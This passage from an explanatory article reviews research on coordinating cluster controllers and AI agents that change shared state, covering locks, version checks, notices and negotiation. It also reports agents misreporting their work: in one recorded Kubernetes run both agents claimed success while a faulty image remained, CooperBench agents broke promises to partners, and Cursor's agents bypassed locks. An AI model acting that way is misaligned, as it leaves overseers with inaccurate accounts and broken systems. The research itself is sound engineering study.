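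The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method in economics, gives participants a reason to report their scores honestly. The arbiter chooses the option with the highest total score and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. In the example, if the cost controller is honest, the arbiter picks 8 pods, as it would have without that controller, so the controller is charged nothing and keeps its score of 2. If the cost controller doubles its scores, the arbiter picks 4 pods, which are really worth 9 to it. But this lowers the latency controller's score from 10 to 1, so the cost controller is charged 9 and ends up with 0, less than the 2 it would have had by being honest.

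This works only if the charge matters to someone. A deduction in a log doesn't affect a controller, so the money would have to come out of a budget that its team cares about. The charge also has to be in the same units as the scores, so a common scale is still necessary.

### Radio apps from competing vendors

Honest scores are harder to count on when the controllers come from different companies. In open radio networks, or O-RAN, for example, a mobile operator can run apps from several vendors to adjust the same base stations. One app might try to save energy while another tries to increase data speeds.

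The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, divides conflicts between these apps into three types:

- **Direct:** two apps request different values for the same setting, such as a base station's transmission power.
- **Indirect:** the apps change different settings that affect the same thing. One tilts an antenna and another changes the signal level at which phones switch to a neighbouring station, and both changes move the boundary between the two stations' areas.
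- **Implicit:** the apps change different settings for different purposes, and one harms the other through a connection that nobody has identified in advance.

In this scheme, a disagreement between controllers over the number of pods is a direct conflict, and the loop between the horizontal and vertical autoscalers is an indirect one. The type of conflict largely determines when an arbiter can act. The arbiter can catch a direct conflict by comparing the two requests before carrying out either. For an indirect conflict, it usually has to check the network's performance after a change and reverse the change if the result is bad. Implicit conflicts are the hardest, because the only sign of them may be a drop in performance, which could have many other causes.

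The three types differ in how visible the conflict is, and each can be either a goal conflict or interference. Visibility matters because an arbiter can't weigh an effect that no app has predicted. In a scheme like Corybantic, an app harmed by an implicit conflict would score the other app's proposal at zero, so the harm wouldn't count against it.

### Who sets the weights

Each of these designs relies on a decision that someone made outside it. At Microsoft, engineers gave upgrades the high-priority lock and chose 50% as the minimum capacity. In the power study, designers or operators supply the power limits. Corybantic adds up dollars, but someone still has to write the code that converts a slow page or a higher risk of failure into dollars.

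In Ferguson and Guha's *Participatory Networking*, a network's administrators delegate parts of their control to users and programs. The system resolves conflicts between users who don't trust each other, while keeping a basic level of fairness and security. The delegation determines who may request what, as long as all the users accept the same administrators.

In a company with one checkout service, a manager responsible for both the cloud bill and sales could choose the weights for cost and latency. If the two controllers belong to separate teams with separate budgets, neither team can set the weights for the other. A mobile operator has authority over its own network, but its vendors write the code that scores each proposal. Even if the operator sets equal weights, it may get the outcome favored by whichever vendor gives the most extreme scores.

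## What goes wrong when AI agents change the same state?

Controllers run fixed code, so an engineer can predict how each will respond to a given reading. Companies now also run AI agents (tool-using language models) on clusters and code repositories, often several at a time. These agents leave much more time for collisions than controllers do.

A controller usually takes a fraction of a second to compare two values and write the result. An agent reads a value, then generates text for seconds or minutes to work out what to do before it writes. The value stays in the agent's context, the running record of its session, and the agent treats it as current until the next read.

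Suppose other programs change each object about once every ten minutes, at random times. If a controller takes 50 milliseconds between reading and writing, the chance that the value has changed in between is about 1 in 12,000. For an agent that takes two minutes, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−2/10), or 18%. Agents also read many objects, for instance when they search a whole repository. If an agent read 20 objects two minutes ago, the chance that at least one has changed since is 98%. Most of those changes won't affect the task, but the agent has to find out which ones do.

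An agent's task is usually a few sentences of ordinary language, so the agent must decide which objects the task covers. It also stops once it judges the task finished, whereas a controller keeps checking.

### A trial copy of a faulty service

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run of two agents working on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had given three services (geo, profile and reservation) the wrong image, which is the packaged program that a container runs. The repair agent had to find every affected Deployment and restore the correct image. Its task came from AIOpsLab, a set of cluster faults that Microsoft Research published for testing agents.

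The release agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of geo. At the next release, the canary would take a small share of live traffic to test the new version before everyone used it. The agent had to read geo's image and create a new Deployment with the same image but no pods yet.

| Seconds | What happens | geo's image | Trial copy's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The repair agent lists the Deployments and finds three with the faulty image | Faulty | – |
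| 4.5 | The release agent reads geo's image | Faulty | – |
| 6.1 | The release agent creates the trial copy with the image it read | Faulty | Faulty |
| 8.2 | The repair agent corrects the three Deployments it found | Correct | Faulty |

Both agents reported success. The trial copy had no pods, so it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent real users to the faulty image.

If the repair agent had finished first, the release agent would have copied the correct image. If the release agent had gone first, it would have copied the faulty image, but the repair agent would then have found and corrected all four faulty Deployments. Either way, the trial copy would have ended up with the correct image. The recorded result matches neither order, so the run was not serializable. This was interference, because a correct copy of a correct service would have satisfied both tasks.

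One common way to keep agents from conflicting is to give each its own files or objects to change. Lyu and colleagues point out that these two agents already did this, because the repair agent changed only existing Deployments and the release agent only created a new one. They still conflicted because each had read information that was about to go out of date. The release agent relied on an image that the repair agent was about to replace, and the repair agent relied on a list that was about to become incomplete.

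Kubernetes' ownership records and version checks would not have detected this either. No field had two writers, nothing else had changed the three Deployments that the repair agent updated, and a new object has no earlier version to check. Even rereading geo's image just before creating the copy would not have helped, because the faulty image was still live at 6.1 seconds. A controller designed to keep the two images equal would have corrected the copy on its next pass.

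According to Lyu and colleagues, "No stronger model would act differently". That seems right for the release agent's steps in the table, but not for the whole run. The repair agent's final check listed the new trial copy, and the agent judged it outside the incident. Its task was to find every affected Deployment, so a more careful agent might have looked at the copy's image and corrected it.

The run was one of ten test cases. For each, Lyu and colleagues took a task from an existing benchmark and wrote a second task that would collide with it. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. Because the tasks were written to collide, this figure indicates how badly agents can do when that happens, but doesn't measure how often ordinary tasks collide.

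### The argument that many failures are like this

*Position*, a paper by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are really concurrency failures, although people tend to blame poor communication. In its example of a stale read, one agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the program doesn't run.

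They also describe lost updates between agents that edit the same file, and late corrections, where one agent announces a plan and a second corrects it, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

If the paper is right, better prompts and more discussion between agents will help less than the kinds of protection databases have long used. The paper limits this claim to agents that share changeable state while they reason, and accepts that agents with separate inputs run less risk.

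The examples are plausible, and the trial copy is a measured case of the same kind. But Yang and colleagues rely on other people's results to support their claim about *many* failures, and some of those results are only loosely relevant. For instance, they cite MegaAgent, a system that finished in 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel and 4,505 seconds when they didn't. This shows that parallel work saves time, not that collisions cause failures. Their main evidence comes from two studies that count failures and one that compares shared and separate workspaces.

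### What the failure counts include

The first count comes from MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they analysed more than 200 run records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. Problems with the specification made up 41.77% of failures, "inter-agent misalignment" 36.94%, and poor checking of the result 21.30%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 runs labelled by a language model.

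The 36.9% covers a much broader category of failures than the stale reads and inconsistent state that Yang and colleagues attribute it to. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists types such as restarting a conversation and losing its context, drifting away from the task, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting inconsistently with one's own reasoning.

Timing doesn't define any of these types, but it could explain some cases. For example, an agent that seems to ignore a correction may not have received it yet. Other cases have little to do with timing. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme to its own agents' runs and puts misalignment at 32.3%. Five of the six types account for 19.1 percentage points, which leaves 13.2 for actions that don't match the agent's own reasoning, a mistake an agent can make while working alone.

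The second count comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper. Each run split the data for a computing problem among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information until every agent could give the correct answer. The 1,620 runs covered every combination of 30 tasks, six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three openly available models. The success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next.

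In 37.2% of the runs that Yang and colleagues examined for causes of failure, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents gave different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent had all the data but miscalculated. These groups overlap. The researchers classify the first two as concurrency failures and add them to get 67.1% of failures.

That sum is wrong because it counts the 67 runs that had both problems twice, and because the percentages are shares of all the runs (about 301), including the 153 that succeeded. Counting each affected run once gives 135 runs, or 45% of the total. If all 135 failed, they make up 91% of the 148 failures, so the correction doesn't weaken the argument.

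The classification is more doubtful. The input data never changes during a Silo-Bench run, so a change to it can't cause an agent to fail. The agents also already work in synchronised rounds, where they all act at once and receive each other's messages at the start of the next round. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. A rule that made it wait for the rest would have helped, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but so would judging better whether it had enough information.

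Liu and colleagues' Silo-Bench paper mainly attributes these failures to how the agents reason when they combine the information they have gathered. If collisions over shared state caused most of the failures, agents that communicated through shared files might be expected to do worst. With DeepSeek they did, succeeding in 31.5% of runs, compared with 38.9% for direct messages and 40.4% for broadcasts. With the other two models, shared files ranked second of the three methods.

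### Giving each agent its own copy

An experiment that changes how agents share their work provides better evidence than labels applied afterwards. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested CAID, a system in which a manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own copy of the files, tests its changes, and merges them into a main version. If a merge fails, the engineer whose work caused the conflict has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

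*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls such separate copies the cornerstone of parallel work by agents in 2026. The copies postpone conflicts until the merge, when standard tools can detect them.

Geng and Neubig compared this arrangement with a team that shared one workspace and with a single agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams had two engineers when reproducing research papers and four when writing software libraries.

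| Task | One agent | Team, shared workspace | Team, separate workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 20 research papers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Writing 16 Python libraries | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

In the shared workspace, the manager had instructions to assign engineers different files and warn them not to interfere with each other. As with the trial copy, dividing up the writes was not enough. The shared team did slightly worse than one agent on the research papers but better on the libraries, and Geng and Neubig attribute the better result to the libraries' clearer file structure.

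This is the best support for the position paper, but it is fairly weak. The team with separate workspaces beat the single agent on 13 of the 20 papers (one-sided *p* = 0.046). Geng and Neubig report no such test for separate against shared workspaces, which is the comparison that matters here. The team also cost roughly twice as much as the single agent and took about 15% longer.

Results with separate workspaces also varied widely between runs. In two runs on the same library, CAID passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned an agent to a file that much of the other code depended on. Protection against collisions would not have prevented this planning failure.

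Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, found that agents working together often failed even when neither could change the other's files. In each of their 652 tasks, two agents add one feature each to the same software. The features are compatible but involve overlapping or interdependent code. The researchers confirmed that they were compatible by writing a joint solution for each group of features. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merge both agents' changes and run the tests for both features.

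Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise success. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed even though their changes merged.

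Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 26%, communication broke down, such as when questions went unanswered. The broken promises and unanswered questions are hard to describe as timing problems.

The 42% is more ambiguous. Each agent worked from a copy of the code that never received its partner's changes, so Yang and colleagues could reasonably call that a stale view. But the agent had been told about those changes in a message and failed to take them into account. CAID's engineers could fetch the merged code and test it before the final result counted, a step the CooperBench agents didn't have. Separate workspaces prevent agents from overwriting each other's work, but someone still has to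 check that the combined work functions.

### Will more capable models sort this out?

Yang and colleagues argue that better models alone won't fix these failures, even if misunderstanding causes many of them. As the number of agents grows, they argue, a conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. They add that negotiating in ordinary language is expensive and that engineers can't easily inspect or debug a skill that exists only in a model's weights.

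Suppose each pair of agents has a 5% chance of colliding during a job, independently of the other pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. But a collision need not cause a failure if the agents notice and repair it. If they repair nine out of ten collisions, the chance that at least one goes unrepaired is about 20%. More capable models could therefore fail much less often even if they collided just as often. Lyu and colleagues' system depends on agents' ability to make these repairs, since it notifies them of relevant changes and leaves them to judge what needs repair.

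The evidence is mixed on whether better models coordinate better. In Silo-Bench, DeepSeek succeeded more than four times as often as Qwen under the same rules, so the choice of model mattered. In CooperBench, the leading models had the largest gaps between their performance alone and together. The weaker Qwen models had smaller gaps, but they did badly alone and so had less room to drop. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports MAST's expectation that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group.

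All this evidence comes from older models. *MASIF* (2026), which reuses 1,048 of the MAST runs, lists GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the model behind several of the systems. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Geng and Neubig compared shared and separate workspaces on only one model, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

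More recent studies still find a lot of plain miscommunication. *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026) examines agents that failed to solve puzzles together. The most common patterns include moving without confirming the layout (109 cases) and passing on incomplete information (78 cases). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) studies agents that act for different people and hold private information. It adds types of failure that MAST lacks, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful capability. Better models may well reduce such failures, and faster ones would also shorten the time between an agent's read and its write, when collisions can happen.

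Capability helps less when an agent has no sign that anything has changed. A more capable repair agent might have inspected the trial copy in its final check, and a more capable release agent might have read geo's image again before reporting success. But if the release agent had finished before the repair, it would have found the same faulty image and had no reason to change the copy.

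## Which coordination mechanisms still work for AI agents?

Developers have tried a version of each main cluster coordination mechanism on AI agents. The results differ from those with controllers, mostly because an agent spends so long reasoning between reading and writing.

| In a cluster | For agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of objects and fields | Each agent gets its own files or tasks | Agents still read things that others are changing |
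| Leases | Locks on files or tasks | Everyone else waits while the holder thinks |
| Version checks | Abort and retry | A retry can discard minutes of work |
| Admission control | A layer that screens tool calls | Agents and other programs can go around it |

### Dividing up the work

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler in two weeks, using nearly $20,000 of computing. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick a different task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could handle them.

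This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of unrelated tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. The agents then ran into different bugs in different files. Dividing the work became useful again, but only because Carlini had made the parts independent. Some bugs still appeared only when the new compiler handled certain pairs of files.

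*AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace that rejects an agent's claim to a file if another agent already holds it. Other parts of the procedure, such as checking for updates between subtasks, are only advice in the prompt. Agents typically departed from the procedure when a teammate stalled, but they still did better with it than with no coordination. Leases would at least free a stalled agent's files.

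### Locks that last for minutes

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried using locks to coordinate a team of agents with equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains that the agents chose tasks and reported progress in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help.

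A lease would have released forgotten locks, but it wouldn't have prevented the waiting, and a short lease can expire while the agent holding it is still reasoning. Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper that agents need much more skill to manage locks themselves than to work in a system that manages locks for them.

Databases often do this with two-phase locking. A program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps them all until it finishes. Several programs can hold shared locks on the same object, but none of them can change it until the others release theirs.

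If two agents read the same Deployment and both then try to change it, each waits for the other to release its shared lock. This deadlock lasts until the system picks one agent, undoes its changes and restarts it. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they read so much before deciding what to change. A database transaction may take milliseconds, so restarting one wastes little time.

Shorter locks reduce waiting, but they don't protect the data while an agent decides what to do. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested locks that covered only one tool call at a time. When eight agents tried to cancel or modify the same customer order, these locks let through seven conflicting changes per run, as many as with no locks. Each agent had released its lock after reading the order and taken a new one to write, and by then the order had changed.

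### Retries on a live system

With abort and retry, an agent works without locks, and the system checks afterwards whether anything the agent read has changed. If it has, the agent starts again.

Restarting whenever any object changes can waste a lot of time. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 20 objects and thinks for two minutes, the chance that none of them changes is only 1.8%. Under this rule, the agent needs about 55 attempts on average, or nearly two hours for a two-minute task, even though most of the changes wouldn't have affected the task.

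Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. A database can keep a program's changes in a private buffer until they pass the check, and an agent that edits code can work in a separate copy. But an agent repairing a live cluster has to apply a change and observe its effect before it can choose the next step. If the check then fails, the cluster has already started or stopped pods in response to the change.

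Cursor also tried version checks in place of locks. Lin found them simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard problems. The version checks may also have contributed, because a large change takes longer to prepare and is more likely to be out of date when it is ready.

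### Notices in one direction

CoAgent, the system from Lyu and colleagues, lets agents repair their own work instead of making them wait or start over. An ordinary database program can't judge whether a change to something it read matters, but a language model often can. The method works like this:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The aim is for the final result to match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
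2. Every tool call goes through CoAgent, and every tool declares which objects it reads and changes.
3. When an agent reads an object, CoAgent includes changes by agents earlier in the order and leaves out changes by later ones.
4. Writes take effect on the live system immediately. Before each one, CoAgent saves whatever it would need to undo it.
5. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the parts of its work that depended on the old value.
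6. If two agents write to the same object in the wrong order, CoAgent corrects the order itself, without asking either agent.

For example, suppose a service has 4 pods. Agent A comes first in the order and has to set the number to 10. Agent B then has to add 2, so the final number should be 12. If B acts first, the number goes to 6. When A's write arrives, CoAgent undoes B's addition, sets the number to 10 and adds 2 again. If B's task were instead to set the number to 3, CoAgent would record A's late write but never apply it, because B's value would have replaced it anyway.

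Notices go only to later agents because notices in both directions might never end. Lyu and colleagues show this with two agents, where A must set *x* to half of *y* and B must set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 8 and A runs before B, the result is *x* = 4 and *y* = 2. If B runs first, the result is *x* = 2 and *y* = 4.

If the agents run at the same time, both read 8 and write 4. With notices in both directions, each then learns that the other's number is 4 and changes its own to 2. Each change makes the other agent's work out of date and triggers another notice, so both write 1, then ½, and so on.

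If A is first in the order, it writes 4 and finishes, whatever B does. B gets one notice that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if A and B had taken turns.

This works because each agent's task ends. Two controllers that each had to keep one number at half of the other would go on halving the numbers even if they took turns, because both conditions hold only when both numbers are zero.

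Some undo steps need preparation. For instance, a tool that deletes a database has to save a copy first. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, have to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

### Five methods on ten colliding pairs

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on the ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict. Five pairs involved simulated office work, and five involved repairs on a Kubernetes cluster. They ran each pair ten times with each method, for 100 trials per method. A trial passed if the run was serializable.

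| Method | Correct results | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other (serial) | Baseline | 1 | 1 | – |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | Agents acted on old information |
| Two-phase locking | Far above 13% | 1.04 | Well above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | Far above 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts per trial |
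| CoAgent | Within 5% of serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | Agents misjudged a notice in 5 trials |

Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost of running the agents. Running agents in parallel without coordination was only about 1.5 times as fast as running them one at a time, because each pair had to wait for its slower agent. CoAgent therefore kept most of the available speedup. Locking kept almost none of it, and abort and retry was slower than running the agents one at a time.

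In a timed run of the trial-copy case, the agents took 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other. Without coordination, they took 31.8 seconds but left the faulty image in place. With CoAgent, they took 32.8 seconds and got the right result. When the repair agent corrected the original service, the release agent received a notice and changed only the image in its copy. It finished 6.4 seconds after the correction.

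With locking, the same case took 53.1 seconds. The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the release agent lost all its work and spent about 21 seconds waiting. With abort and retry, it took 63.7 seconds because the release agent finished its task, failed the check and had to redo all its work.

### How far the comparison applies

The tasks were designed to conflict, so these results overstate the overhead of locks and retries in ordinary use. The comparison is most relevant to busy shared systems where agents read from many parts of the system.

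All the trials used two agents and an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and the Kubernetes tests ran on a single-node cluster. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to misjudge fewer notices, which is plausible. But five misjudgements in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the trials covered only ten pairs of tasks.

More agents would make the method more error-prone and slower. The last of 20 agents could receive notices caused by all 19 others. If it had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, it would have a 62% chance of making at least one mistake. It would also have to wait for all 19 to finish before it could send an email.

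Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final state always matches the fixed order, assuming each agent succeeds when it works alone, makes every change through a registered tool, and judges every notice correctly. The trials tested the last assumption, and the five failures happened because agents misjudged notices.

The assumption about tools would be hard to meet in a real cluster, because the autoscaler and other controllers write to the API server without going through CoAgent. CoAgent can't put their changes in order or notify agents about them. Undo steps also can't restore everything. If an agent scales a service to zero, CoAgent can scale it back up, but the new pods start with empty memory, like the replacement caching servers in Reddit's outage.

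Agents also usually work through a general command line, which doesn't specify in advance what each command will read or change. CoAgent uses a separate agent to build suitable tools on request. In a test on 71 cluster problems, it built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working undo step. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the problems and took 20% less time than agents with a plain command line, which solved 45. The test didn't measure coordination, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools' hints about what to check.

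A trial can pass even if one agent's instructions aren't carried out. If one agent is told to run 3 pods and another to run 10, the agent later in the order sets the number, and the trial passes.

### Refusing one write instead of restarting

In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, a failed check made an agent restart its whole task. STORM, which Liu, Chen and colleagues built for agents that write code in one shared workspace, rejects only the write that failed the check (*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, 2026).

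STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts an agent's write only if none of the files the agent read has changed since. Otherwise it returns the current file and a list of what changed, so the agent can revise its work without starting again. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, which keeps two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's writes.

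This rule would also settle the example with the two numbers. If A writes first, *x* becomes 4. STORM refuses B's write because B has read the old *x*, and B then writes 2. The first successful write determines the order, so nobody has to fix it in advance. However, STORM checks each write separately, so if an agent has already changed one file based on old information, a later refusal may alert it to the problem but doesn't correct that file.

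Liu and colleagues tested STORM on the same kind of task that Geng and Neubig used, writing 16 Python libraries. They compared it with a single agent and with Geng and Neubig's method of giving each agent a separate copy. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Team, separate copies | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
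| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than separate copies with all three models, but better than a single agent only with Claude. It came first with all three by total tests passed, a measure that gives large libraries more weight. With Claude, increasing the maximum team size from two engineers to eight raised the average from 71.3% to 87.1% and roughly doubled the cost, while the total time stayed about the same. Adding agents helped much more here than it did when Cursor used locks.

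With Claude, a team that shared a workspace and relied only on instructions not to interfere scored 65.4%, about the same as the team with separate copies. This weakens the case for separate copies, which had a small advantage in Geng and Neubig's experiment.

It isn't clear how much of STORM's advantage comes from the version checks, because the agents also had to leave a short comment above each block of code they changed, explaining its purpose. Without these comments, STORM's score with Claude fell to 70.9%, and its lead over separate copies shrank from 19 points to about 7. This suggests that the comments helped more than the checks.

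The check also misses some changes and blocks others unnecessarily. It covers STORM's own editor but can't stop an agent from changing a file through the command line. STORM treats two agents' edits to different functions in the same file as a conflict, even when the edits are compatible. In nearly all the failed runs, it had accepted changes outside an agent's assigned files and changes by several agents to the same file. Each write was based on current files, but the combined changes weren't always compatible.

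### Finding out what an agent has read

A version check requires a record of what an agent relied on. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a server builds this record from its log of each agent's requests, so the agents don't have to report it. In a test on planning data systems, agents based 590 of 639 writes on outdated information without the check, and none of 638 with it.

But the log has large gaps. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of the information that agents used in a single step came from reads visible to the server in that step. A log kept for a whole session covers much more, but Khan estimates that it still captures less than 70% of what agents used. An agent can carry a fact in its context long after reading it, or pass it on in a summary.

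Preventing outdated writes didn't always improve the results either. When each agent wrote its own text, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether the agents had used current or old information. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, every final text contradicted itself with the check for outdated writes, compared with 85.6% when agents could overwrite each other. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent has its own part to write.

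### Holding back what nobody can undo

A screening layer for agents can also delay a request, which Kubernetes admission control cannot do. Atomix (Mohammadi et al.) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and handles each call according to whether it is reversible.

An agent that books a trip might reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, then send a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email. The agent receives a message that the email is queued and carries on. Atomix sends the email only when the whole booking is complete and no earlier work on the same reservations can still arrive. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

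Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have been sent. Atomix sent none, a method that relied on undoing steps afterwards sent 400, and running without any control sent all 500. Two other methods also sent none after the researchers adapted them specifically to the email tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool for Atomix, it sent 300, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

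Holding back an email is easy because the agent rarely needs to know what happens next. But an agent that restarts a service to see if that fixes a fault can't continue until the restart has happened.

In these tests, version checks prevented every conflicting change without making any agent wait, while Lyu and colleagues got poor results from abort and retry. The two results are compatible if the loss from a retry depends mostly on how long the agent had been working. Each agent's thinking in these tests was a single model call of about 0.7 seconds, whereas a retry in the trial-copy case discarded about 32 seconds of work.

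*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) also relies on undo steps. It is named after the saga, a 1987 database technique that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with one that reverses it. SagaLLM adds separate checks on the agents' output and a record of the information they need later. The system helps when a plan fails halfway, for instance when a cancelled flight makes a hotel booking useless. Lyu and colleagues point out that it was designed for steps that run in sequence and has no mechanism for ordering the work of agents that run simultaneously.

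### Hundreds of agents

After locks and version checks worked poorly, Cursor organized its agents into a hierarchy. Planners divide the project into tasks and can hand parts of it to other planners. Workers each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the code and report back to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with each other. Lin reports that this system ran for a week building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

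Cursor first used an extra agent, much like an arbiter, to check and merge the other agents' work. It became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor now accepts a low, steady rate of errors and some conflicts because it expects other agents to fix them soon. Lin recommends a separate clean-up before each release.

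This works more like a controller than a database. The code may be wrong at any moment, but agents keep correcting it. That suits a project nobody uses until the clean-up is done, but on a live cluster, users would run into the errors before agents fixed them.

The hierarchy may also suit how current agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no one in charge. Cursor's first team consisted of peers, whereas the workers in its hierarchy are in effect tools for the planners.

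The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

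Mathematical proof is unusually well suited to large teams. Once an agent has proved an intermediate theorem, other agents can rely on it days later, as long as nobody changes the definitions. The proof checker also rejects any step that doesn't follow from the others. In a cluster, however, the number of pods can change a minute after an agent reads it, and the API server will accept a request for 3 pods or 10 without checking which is right.

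## Can a cluster test how AI agents behave when their goals are incompatible?

Lyu and colleagues got good results on a live cluster by keeping two agents from interfering with each other. Their method assumes that each agent starts from a state in which it can succeed, whatever order the agents run in. If a pair of tasks breaks this assumption, they attribute the failure to specification rather than coordination. That limit is reasonable for a method that decides the order of agents' work, but it excludes goal conflict. For example, one team may want lower spending and another more spare capacity, and both instructions can be sensible even if no setting satisfies both.

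Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave language-model agents opposed goals, mostly in simulations of other shared systems.

### Cost against resilience on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a conflict between cluster controllers. Two agents running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to agree on how to use the diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power grid. For the same hour, the cost agent's plan drew 0.6 megawatts from the generators and 0.34 from the batteries, while the resilience agent's plan saved the fuel and charged the batteries at 0.34 megawatts.

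The researchers ran 20 trials of each of three methods: direct negotiation between the agents, negotiation through a mediator agent, and negotiation through a fixed formula that gave an agent more weight as it moved towards the latest compromise. In the scores below, 1 is an agent's best possible outcome and 0 is its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
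| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, because the cost agent put more weight on the batteries than the generators and could give up diesel with little loss. Poudel and colleagues also calculated which outcomes were efficient, meaning neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. Direct negotiation reached these outcomes, but its results varied a lot between trials and shared the sacrifice less evenly.

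In one trial with the formula, the agents failed to agree within ten rounds. The resilience agent cut its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not let the batteries discharge at all. The formula's last weighted average took effect anyway.

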